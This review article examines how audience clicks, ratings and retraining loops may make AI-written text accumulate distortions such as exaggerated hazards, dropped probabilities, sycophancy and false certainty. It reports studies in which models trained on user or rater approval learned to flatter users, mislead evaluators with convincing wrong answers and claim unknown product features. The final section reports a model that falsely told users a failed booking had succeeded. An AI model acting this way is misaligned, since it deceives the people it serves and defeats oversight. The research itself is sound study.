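# Which distortions accumulate when AI text is repeatedly selected by audiences

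## From audience choices to the next model's training

Language models write news summaries, advertisements, posts and chat replies, and people choose among these texts by clicking, sharing, rating, buying or voting. Companies record the choices and can train the next model on the texts people chose. A slight preference among readers may then become a habit of the next model, even if that preference does not favor accuracy. Researchers in machine learning and in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and practices change as people pass them on, have examined parts of this process. They disagree about whether errors build up this way and, if so, which ones.

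Suppose a safety regulator reports that four of 20,000 electric heaters overheated, which could have started a fire, but no one was injured. A news app has a language model write two summaries of the report. One gives the figures, while the other omits them and warns that a popular heater can overheat and start a fire. Readers open the warning more often, so the app keeps it, and the model's developer later adds it to the training text for its next model.

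The example has four steps: writing, exposure, selection and training. Writing limits the later steps, because readers cannot choose a summary that the model never produced. Exposure determines who sees which text. Ranking software usually influences this and often favours items that are already popular, so an early lead can bring a text still more readers. Audience selection is the readers' choices that determine which texts the app keeps or spreads. The app records only an audience signal, a measure such as click rate, which does not show why anyone clicked. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make texts like the kept ones more probable. The effect extends well beyond texts about heaters, as the next model also becomes slightly more likely to write the same kind of warning about ladders or medicines. If that model's texts are then shown to an audience and the selected ones are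 used to train its successor, the cycle is a retraining loop.

### Routes into training

The most direct route runs through ratings and paired comparisons. A person sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict such verdicts, and the developer then trains the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, described a loop of this kind at Meta, which ran through 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their reward model gives each reply a score r and takes the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B to be

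1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means odds of about 73 to 27. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit the recorded judgments.

Paid annotators stood in for the audience and made most of the judgments, ranking replies by how engaging they found them. Users played a smaller part. Meta's team tried several user signals and kept two for choosing training data: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. The team found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It also discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward length or emojis in themselves.

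Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained a Llama model on the predictions together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. User ratings also contributed to the best-known failure of training on user feedback, the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

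A/B tests compare whole versions of a model by assigning users to them at random and measuring what the users do. Han and colleagues tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. A small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of actual hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Replies grew more positive and bubbly, and the version with the larger weight lost more on the helpfulness score. Over-optimising for hearts produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" At Meta's character service, seven of eight newly deployed models beat the baseline in week-long tests, with gains of up to 19.4% in depth of engagement. Such tests can shape later training even if no user rates a text, because a company draws its next training data from conversations with the version it deploys.

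A developer can also fine-tune a model, that is, continue its training, directly on texts that did well. The news app might collect its most-opened summaries of the month and train the model to write more like them. Meta does something similar, but uses a predictor of what users like to choose the training texts. Han and colleagues had the model write four candidate replies to a prompt and updated it on the one that scored best. Nie and colleagues rebuilt their set of selected replies from recent user traffic for every new model. With a predictor, developers can select replies without showing users the rejected candidates, but any mistake it makes about what users like also goes into the training data.

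Audience choices can affect the next model's training without anyone planning it. People share an AI-written text, other sites copy it, and a developer who later collects web pages for training picks up more copies of it than of a text people ignored. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues considered it inevitable that future models will train on a mixture of human and machine text, and that human choices will help shape the mixture. They were predicting where the web is heading and did not trace any particular text from its first share into a training set. Removing duplicate pages before training would weaken the effect.

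The evidence for the first two routes is solid and comes from live products with very large numbers of users. But neither hearts nor engagement measures accuracy. The Meta results establish that audience choices can change a model, but they don't show which errors change as a result.

### Copying, choosing and rewriting

In a retraining loop, audiences select texts, and a model trained on the winners then writes new ones that differ from them. Scholars of human culture have argued for decades over the same two processes, selection and change in transmission. In the 1970s and 1980s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture. In their models, people mostly copy faithfully and adopt some ideas more readily than others, much as parents pick a baby's name from those already in use. The French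 social scientist Dan Sperber objected, most fully in *Explaining Culture* (1996), that people seldom copy ideas and instead rebuild them from what they heard and what they already know, to suit their own purposes.

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) illustrates the point with a lecturer who misspells a word. Students write the word in their notes as they know it instead of copying the misspelling, which removes the error.

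Cultural attraction theory generalises from such cases. A story or practice can stay stable in a population even though everyone alters it, provided that the alterations tend in the same direction. Versions then cluster around certain forms, which Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, call attractors. Retellings of Cinderella vary in wording but tend to keep the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these details are easy to remember. For Sperber, an attractor is a statistical pattern that still needs a causal explanation, which may involve memory, perception or the surroundings. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four meanings of the word in use, one broad enough to cover any version that becomes more common. The narrower meaning, a form towards which texts drift when people or models repeatedly rewrite them, is more useful for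 studying a retraining loop because it distinguishes the effects of rewriting from those of selection.

Attraction can preserve a story as well as distort it. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* points out that people can pass on a legend very accurately when it already fits their biases, while the same mental processes will drastically change a legend that does not fit.

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe selection as changing how common a version is without altering its wording, and rewriting as changing the version itself. In the heater example, readers who click on the warning make it more common. A model that drops the words "four of 20,000" while shortening the article has rewritten it, which could happen even without an audience.

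Selection and attraction can pull beliefs in different directions. Henrich and Boyd modelled this conflict using beliefs about the moon. At one extreme people think of it as a being with intentions, at the other as a big rock, and ideas in between drift towards one end or the other because their parts fit together badly. If people are slightly more inclined to learn from those near the rock end, the whole population ends up there, however strong the pull of the other extreme. Claidière and Sperber replied that this result assumes that the version people favour is itself an attractor. If people favour a mixed theory of the moon, the population still settles at one of the two ends, whichever one attracts the favoured mixture. And if attraction is probabilistic, so that a belief can sometimes escape, the relative strength of selection and attraction matters.

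Acerbi and Mesoudi found the reply more convincing but thought that only experiments could settle how the two processes combine. Applied to language models, the reply implies that an audience may not get the text it rewards. For example, readers might prefer a tone that the model rarely sustains, and repeated rounds of selection would then lead to the closest tone that the model produces easily.

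### Chains and the three phases of transmission

The standard way to observe rewriting is the transmission chain, in which one participant reads a story and retells it, the next receives only that retelling, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, he wrote that he designed the experiments to study the combined effect of changes made by many individuals. Details dropped out along his chains, and what survived depended on what the participants already knew. Bartlett concluded that remembering is a kind of reconstruction.

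In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) replaced the participants with a chain of 50 language-model agents that passed a story along. Stretches of unchanged repetition alternated with bursts of change. From about the 14th story to the 41st, the versions stayed close in content, which the researchers read as a possible attractor, and the word "magic" survived almost throughout. With a single chain, it is hard to tell an attractor from chance. Many chains that started with different stories and converged on similar content would be much better evidence.

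In a classic transmission chain, participants can't choose what to read or whether to pass it on. *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* (Eriksson and Coultas, 2014) therefore divides transmission into three phases: choosing to receive, remembering and retelling ("encode-and-retrieve"), and choosing to pass on. A content bias, a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others, can act in any phase.

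A click belongs to the first phase because the reader decides from the headline, before seeing the rest. A share belongs to the last phase. Stubbersfield's *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* notes that electronic sharing requires no recall, so a forwarded article skips the middle phase and arrives intact. A model's rewrite only loosely resembles the middle phase, since a model summarising a report can still see the report. Retraining resembles it more closely, because the kept texts change the model's parameters and the model later writes without seeing those texts. A thumbs-up has no exact counterpart. It comes after reading, and in a retraining loop it works like a decision to pass the text on, even if the user meant it only as thanks.

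Eriksson and Coultas tested the phases of transmission with urban legends in more and less disgusting versions. In one experiment, participants only retold the stories from memory. In another, they chose what to read and what to pass along. Disgusting material survived better in both. Acerbi and Mesoudi noticed that mildly disgusting material was still present at the end of the retelling chains but had vanished from the chains based only on choice. This gives some reason to expect that clicks and shares can filter texts more strictly than retelling from memory does, although it is a single comparison between experiments with different designs and concerns only disgust.

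### Emphasis and falsehood

Urban legends are a poor test of accuracy, and people who prefer alarming text don't necessarily prefer false text. Suppose clicks lead the news app to report on faulty appliances every week instead of every month. If each fault is real and each report gives its scale, the app has changed its emphasis without making a false claim, though some readers may come to overestimate how common such faults are.

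The winning heater summary is harder to judge. The heater can overheat, as the summary states, but the summary leaves out the rate. That rate is four in 20,000, or one in 5,000, and a reader without the figure might well guess one in fifty. Leaving out a hazard's probability can mislead readers even when every word is correct, and it counts as a distortion, which is a systematic departure from what the evidence supports. False claims and exaggerations ("thousands of homes at risk") are also distortions, as is false certainty, which means stating a claim more firmly than its evidence allows ("this heater will overheat").

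Retraining makes the omission matter more. If a developer trains a model on many reports paired with their most-clicked summaries, the model also learns what to leave out. It may then drop the figure from a report on a drug's side effects, where a patient's decision could depend on it. A check for false sentences would pass all these summaries. Counting alarming words would flag them, but would also flag fully justified warnings, so any useful measure has to compare the summary with its source.

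### Four answers

One answer is that exaggerated danger accumulates because readers favour threat, bad news and strong emotion. Another is that flattery and false certainty accumulate because people reward replies that agree with them and sound sure. A third is that the main cause is the model, whose bland defaults return with each rewriting, whatever the audience picked. The sceptical answer is that little lasting distortion accumulates, because readers also care about accuracy and developers filter data, run tests and mix in text from outside the loop.

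## The view that threat, bad news and emotion accumulate

The argument that warnings of danger accumulate starts with the difference between two mistakes. A person who ignores a true warning that a plant is poisonous may die, while a person who heeds a false one only misses a meal. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compared this to smoke detectors, which are designed to be so sensitive that they go off at burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse. They argued that natural selection made people similarly quick to believe warnings about hazards. Good news is different because missing a real opportunity is only sometimes worse than chasing a false one.

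Suppose a precaution costs c, the harm costs D to someone who took no precaution, and the warning has a probability p of being true. The precaution pays when

pD > c, that is, when p > c/D.

If a precaution takes an hour and the harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 hours, it is worth acting on any warning with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. People who follow this rule will act on many false warnings and still be better off. But they can follow it without believing the warnings, as when a careful person unplugs a heater they think is almost certainly safe. Fessler and colleagues claimed that people also believe warnings more readily.

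To test this, they worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, much as one can report either the share of people an activity harms or the share it leaves unharmed. Each of 202 American volunteers saw one version of every fact, supposedly from the news, and rated how true it was from 1 to 7. Hazard versions averaged 4.74 and benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 volunteers gave 4.59 and 4.16. Both versions rested on the same fact, so nobody had better reason to believe one than the other. The gap is less than half a point, though, and the volunteers had nothing at stake.

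Volunteers who saw the world as dangerous believed the hazard statements slightly more. Fessler and colleagues thought, but did not test, that this could produce a spiral in which talk of danger makes people feel vulnerable and so more willing to believe the next warning.

People may also benefit from giving warnings, because mentioning a danger may make them seem more competent. Boyer and Parren (2015, *Threat-related information suggests competence*) found evidence for this in five studies in which participants judged which of two sources knew more when only one mentioned a danger. If people rate chat replies in the same way, a model could earn better ratings by adding warnings that the evidence does not call for.

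### What survives retelling

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) ran 92 transmission chains of four people each, using a story about a girl on a flight to Australia. Some events were plainly good, such as a move to business class, and others plainly bad, such as a seat near a man with a nasty cold. Others were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, perhaps to help her or perhaps to rob her.

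Bad events survived better than good ones, and the ambiguous events became more negative as participants passed the story down the chain. Where more bad events survived, participants also tended to interpret the ambiguous ones negatively. The researchers used videos to raise or lower participants' anxiety. Higher anxiety did not strengthen the effect, although the researchers had expected it to.

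Omitting the move to business class makes the journey sound worse without making any sentence false. Describing the man as a thief is more serious, because the original was unclear about whether he stole anything.

In a discussion of the study at Cognition and Culture (2017), Piers Kelly pointed out that fiction needs problems to be interesting, and wondered what participants would have done with a story they believed to be true. Someone passing on a safety report is not trying to tell an interesting story. Thomas Müller wanted a comparison with neutral events, and suspected that good events would also have outlasted neutral ones. If so, bad events owe part of their advantage to being eventful.

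Social information also survives well, possibly for a separate reason. In 2006 Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar found that gossip, such as a student's affair with a professor, survived their chains more fully and accurately than material about one person's doings or the physical surroundings. In a second experiment, everyday dealings between people survived just as well as the gossip, so scandal gave no added advantage. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, linked the result to the hypothesis that primate intelligence evolved mainly to handle complex social life. That hypothesis does not depend on the harm from missed dangers. The finding also concerns what people kept from the original, although *Data and reanalysis in R for Mesoudi, Whiten & Dunbar (2006)* includes totals that count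 statements people made up along the way.

### Choosing which warnings to pass on

It is hard to tell from a retelling experiment whether people kept a warning because they remembered it or because they wanted to pass it on. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer largely removed the need for memory in *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018). According to the American Council on Science and Health, volunteers read a short description of a product such as hair dye, running shoes or acne medication. Two of its eight sentences mentioned a danger, two some other drawback, and four were neutral. Twenty-five people chose seven sentences to share, the next 25 chose six from those, and so on for five rounds.

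Warnings lasted longer than other drawbacks and much longer than neutral sentences. They still lasted longest when the sentence called the danger rare or put its probability at 2%. Blaine and Boyer then added benefits that buyers would get "almost always" or 95% of the time, and these came a close second. When participants could ask for further details, they did so 63% of the time for unlikely dangers, 38% for other drawbacks and 34% for likely benefits. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, Blaine and Boyer concluded that a general taste for negative or emotional material does not explain the preference for warnings.

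This design is closer to audience selection than a retelling chain is, because participants chose among finished sentences and could not alter them. It also shows that selection by itself produces little falsehood. The word "rare" was part of the sentence, so it stayed with the warning to the end of the chain. The final description of the product was lopsided, but every statement in it was as accurate as at the start. The danger would be overstated only if a model later dropped "rare" when rewriting the warning.

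The volunteers were paid to choose and were reading about products, a subject on which warnings are useful. They might have chosen differently on social media, since Acerbi compared sharing with retelling in 2022 and found that threats had no advantage in sharing.

### When retelling adds new dangers

Some chains do generate falsehoods. Among the human experiments, the clearest case of retelling that adds unsupported risks is a study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, who gave the first person in each ten-person chain six media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and new information appeared in them, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation* (Hills, 2018) reports that key facts about triclosan's usefulness soon disappeared, while people kept the risks and added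 others that the articles did not support.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked whether the subject makes a difference. They ran 14 chains of eight positions. Seven chains were about nuclear energy, a "dread risk" that people associate with uncontrollable and deadly accidents, and seven were about food additives, which worried participants less. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced good and bad points, then wrote a message for the next person.

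On average, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster on dreaded subjects, but when they compared the two trends directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.62). The data therefore support the claim that statements on the dreaded subject were more negative overall much more strongly than the claim that their negativity rose faster.

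A negative statement is not necessarily false. The coders counted "Remember Chernobyl?" as negative, along with the correct remark that nuclear energy produces radioactive waste. At a typical step, participants had a 43% chance of altering a statement in the nuclear chains and a 46% chance in the additive chains. But the coders compared each message with the one before it, not with the evidence, so it is unclear how many of the changes were errors.

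As an attempt at correction, each chain split into two branches from the sixth position on. In one branch the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, and in the other they also saw the four original articles. The articles improved the details. The rate of altered statements was 20% for people who saw them and 61% for those who did not, and the messages of those who saw them included much more new material. In the nuclear chains, however, the messages in the branch with the articles were still more negative than those at the start, and their negative share did not differ reliably from that in the other branch.

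The test had only seven nuclear chains, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, these participants wrote mostly about the dangers even with a balanced source in front of them. Developers who mix reference data (text from outside the loop) into each round of training might likewise find that it corrects figures but not the slant. Knowledge seemed to help more, since across both subjects, people who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages.

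### Fear and other emotions

Fessler and colleagues also looked for the preference in material that had already spread. Seven coders judged 220 urban legends and found hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards were about one and a half times as common as benefits. The researchers expected the imbalance to be strongest on subjects far removed from observable fact, where accuracy is less able to counteract it. By that reasoning, readers would do less to stop false claims about a drug's rare side effects than false claims about yesterday's weather.

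Fear plays a much smaller part in another count of urban legends. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017), in *Cognitive Evolution and the Transmission of Popular Narratives*, coded 254 legends and found content meant to amuse in 47% of them, fear in 14% and disgust in 13%. Social information appeared in 77%, and information about injury or survival in 27%. The two counts are compatible, because Fessler's coders counted anything that imposes harm "or other costs" as a hazard, which could include comic misfortunes. Because both collections consist of untrue stories, they show what successful falsehoods look like but cannot show whether falsehoods do better than true stories.

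The preference for unpleasant emotion also varies between populations. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani cite an experiment in which Americans favoured disgusting stories and Indians did not, while both groups favoured amusing ones. In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) used transmission chains to test, among other things, whether a negativity bias gives morally bad content an advantage. They found that retelling favoured morally good content instead.

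A loop that selects text for the emotion it provokes might therefore accumulate funny or heart-warming fabrications as well as alarming ones. The argument about missed dangers is strongest for threats to life and health. It does not cover every kind of bad news, let alone emotion in general.

### A language model in the chain

Although language models did not evolve to heed warnings, they learn from text already filtered by people's preferences about what to write, keep and copy. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, reasoned that a model trained on such text should show the same preferences. They gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people, including those by Bebbington, by Mesoudi, and by Blaine and Boyer.

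The researchers asked the model to summarise a story, making it shorter and leaving out information if necessary. They then gave the model its own summary with the same prompt, and repeated this once to make a chain of three steps. They ran five chains for each experiment and recorded the proportion of each kind of content that the model kept. The effects below are differences between these proportions, so 0.1 means ten percentage points.

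| Material | Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | 0.058 |
| A flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| A flight to Australia | Negative readings of ambiguous events | Positive or still ambiguous | 0.183 |
| A student's day | Social information | Non-social information | 0.321 |
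| Consumer reports | Threats | Negative and neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Consumer reports without the threats | Negative statements | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
| Two creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange content | Other content | 0.076 |

All seven effects were statistically significant and in the direction the human experiments had suggested. The threat effect was by far the largest. In a report on a running shoe, the model kept the statement that the strap could cause sprained ankles and dropped those about smelly fabric and the customisation process.

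Some of this may be good summarising. The consumer reports came with a request to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and that friend would need to know about the ankles. Acerbi and Stubbersfield called the threat bias possibly functional and stressed that "bias" in their field does not mean error. The significance tests are also limited because they rest on five runs of one model on the same material. Those runs measure how much the output varies from run to run, but they cannot show whether the model would treat a different story about a different flight in the same way.

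The cause is uncertain too. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed the biases to the training material, but they could not change that material to test this. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its replies, so the preference for threats could have come from old web pages, from raters, or from both. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models simply inherit their biases. It describes some that seem not to come from training data at all, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people.

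Most of the slant appeared in the first summary. Later summaries stayed roughly the same, as they had in the corresponding human experiments, so repeated rewriting by a fixed model did not make the slant grow each round. For it to keep growing, something would have to change the model, as retraining could, or favour its more slanted outputs, as audience selection could.

### From preference to falsehood

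Four kinds of falsehood follow from this view, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Exaggerated hazards are the best-supported distortion. Text can exaggerate a hazard by leaving out how unlikely it is, as the heater summary did, and every experiment in which warnings outlast neutral facts is evidence of this. Text can also include dangers that nobody observed, but the evidence for this comes from the triclosan chains, in which people invented the dangers. ChatGPT's prompt allowed it to omit information but gave it no reason to add any.

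The view also predicts that accidents will turn into malice. If a report does not say why a manufacturer was slow to recall its heaters, a later version may state that the company hid the fault, which would be added false content. The man with the bag is a small example of this, in both the human chains and ChatGPT's. But both results come from one story, and only from details that were deliberately ambiguous. Neither experiment tested whether a clearly described accident turns into a crime.

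The evidence that invented scandal about people accumulates is much weaker. In the experiments, social information survived retelling, and ChatGPT kept gossip better than ordinary social information, a difference that did not appear in the human study. But gossip that survives retelling can be true. Invented scandal would accumulate only if models sometimes made up an affair or a quarrel and readers selected those versions. That is plausible, but retelling chains do not test what audiences select.

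A summary can confirm a stereotype just by leaving details out. In the dinner-party story, a wife cooks for her husband's boss and also goes out for drinks with friends beforehand. A summary that mentions only the cooking makes her seem more conventional than the full story does. The effect was the smallest in the table (0.058), but it appeared from the first step, whereas people in the original study at first kept more of the details that broke the stereotype.

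### Newer models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected the biases to persist in later models, since developers have little reason to train away a preference for gossip or threats. They were still presenting the original ChatGPT results at a conference in July 2025 (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2025), and nobody seems to have rerun the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. Studies of related questions have produced mixed findings.

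Stereotypes persist in AI text. *StereoTales* (2026) collected open-ended stories from models in several languages and found more than 1,500 overrepresented associations between social groups and traits. Recent models do almost perfectly on tests of recognising bias, with one version of Claude Opus scoring 99.7%, but these tests do not measure bias in a model's open-ended writing. The effects can be small. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared children's stories from 15 models and found that GPT-4.1 used roughly 4,300 words of warmth and togetherness in each set of stories about daughters and 4,000 in each set about sons. For words about acting and achieving, the difference was close to zero and changed direction from one set to the next. Neither study measured what is kept when text is summarised, so they support the prediction about stereotypes only indirectly.

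*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that many biases are growing with each generation of models. But successive models differ in size, data and training methods, so a rise in bias between them does not show that recycled text or audience choices caused it.

Much of the newer evidence on negativity goes against this view. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025), model agents that rated films leaned positive by default. Ghafouri and Ferrara found in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) that chains of Gemini 3 Flash muted emotion. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four somewhat older models on news interviews. Between 7.3% and 8.6% of summaries changed a neutral framing to a negative one, but at least 8.9% changed a negative framing to a neutral one. Such shifts would roughly cancel out across a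 large collection, though an individual reader might still get a summary more negative than its source.

In the most relevant test, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles reduced negative emotion overall, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for bad news. The researchers also examined the exceptions, including 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three AI summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all negative. These summaries had mostly brought the worrying or critical parts forward and dropped the context that made them less alarming, rather than inventing anything.

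Models that usually tone down the news occasionally produce something like the heater summary. If readers prefer alarm, they would select these exceptions by clicking on them.

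## The view that flattery and false certainty accumulate

A chatbot's reply is often about the person rating it, whereas a news summary is usually about the wider world. Suppose someone who owns the heater in the safety report asks a chatbot, "I've left mine on every night for years, so it must be fine, right?" One reply agrees and praises the owner's good sense. Another explains that some of these heaters overheat and that years of normal use do not rule out the fault. If the owner gives the first reply a thumbs-up, the audience signal rewards false reassurance, whereas in the news example a warning won the most clicks.

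Researchers who study training on human approval expect such choices to add up to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring replies to evaluators' quirks so that the replies look better without being better. The researchers argue that people sometimes mistake a pleasing or confident answer for a good one, and that training then makes such answers much more common, so the typical falsehood would be a comforting one.

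### From ratings to habits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on paired comparisons, then uses it to train a chat model. The training usually penalizes the chat model for drifting too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out where a mistake by raters enters this process and how it grows. In their idealised version, a model that originally wrote reply y with probability π₀(y) ends up writing it with probability

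π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reply's score, β measures how hard the developer optimises, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the original model has only two replies for the heater owner and agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply over the correction 60% of the time, so a reward model that uses the same formula as Meta's scores agreement about 0.41 higher. The trained model then agrees 27% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 5 and 94% with β = 10, although raters favoured agreement by only 60 to 40. Optimisation would also amplify a preference for the correction. If raters had favoured it by the same margin, training with β = 10 would have cut agreement to below 1%.

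The reward model learns whether to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, raters might compare one agreeing reply with ten different corrections, preferring it to nine of them by 60 to 40 but preferring the tenth correction by 98 to 2. The corrections would then have a slightly higher average score, even though the agreeing reply won nine of the ten comparisons. One very good explanation can therefore outweigh many dull ones. Training also has no agreement to amplify if the model never endorses the false belief in the first place.

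Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The experiment confirms the mechanism, although correction scored higher on most prompts.

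### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy was easy to find in the chatbots of 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to have written it.

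Praise can be hard to call false, because whether a poem is brilliant is not a question of fact. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the poem the same and changing only what the user said about it. If the praise increases, the increase cannot be due to the poem's quality. Repeatedly selecting for such praise would give writers less and less information about their work.

The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But people also preferred truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage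 points.

In a separate test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a flattering reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but still chose flattery 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had chosen each flattering reply from 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe unusually persuasive flattery. They suggest that a loop would mostly build up endorsements of errors that raters cannot easily recognise.

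Optimizing replies for Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies instead reduced the repetition of mistakes and the tendency to change answers to fit users' beliefs. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so ratings were not its only source.

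### Answers that look right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter their own prompts and choose between two models' replies. The other had learned from people's judgments of arguments like those in the task. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people tend to make. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students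 had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but their mistakes became harder to spot. The trained question-answering model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that persuaded one evaluator. Evaluators were more often completely confident that a wrong answer was right. The task required the model to argue for one answer, which left it little room to express doubt. But the flawed reward still mattered, because a model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

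*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping experiment that compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In the experiment, a shopper asked an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open.

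When the information was missing, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The trained model's most common error was therefore false certainty, in which it turned "unknown" into "yes". More than 80% of its replies received the top satisfaction rating.

Training changed the model's claims to shoppers more than its estimated beliefs, so the model had not simply become worse at judging the products. Liang and colleagues estimated these beliefs by asking the model multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability of each answer. They also computed an index equal to one minus the strength of the correlation between the estimates and the claims, so 1 means the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

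Training also increased vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" by 26.8%, and statements that were true but misleading by 57.8%. A count of hedging words could therefore make the assistant seem more cautious, even though it had stopped telling shoppers that it did not know whether a phone supported 5G. Rewriting can also remove hedges with no audience involved. On two other sets of questions, the various kinds of misleading language rose by only about 4% to 10%, so the extreme rates were specific to the shopping task the model had trained on.

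### Training on thumbs from users

None of these experiments repeated the cycle of writing, rating and training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users. In each round, a version of Llama-3-8B talked with the simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and was trained on them before the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from single ratings rather than paired comparisons.

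In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the model low ratings when it mentioned the error. Over successive rounds, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user wanted to go to New York in such weather. The false report is the clearest example of overstated success, which is likely to spread wherever people rate work before they can check it. In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage drug use or violence.

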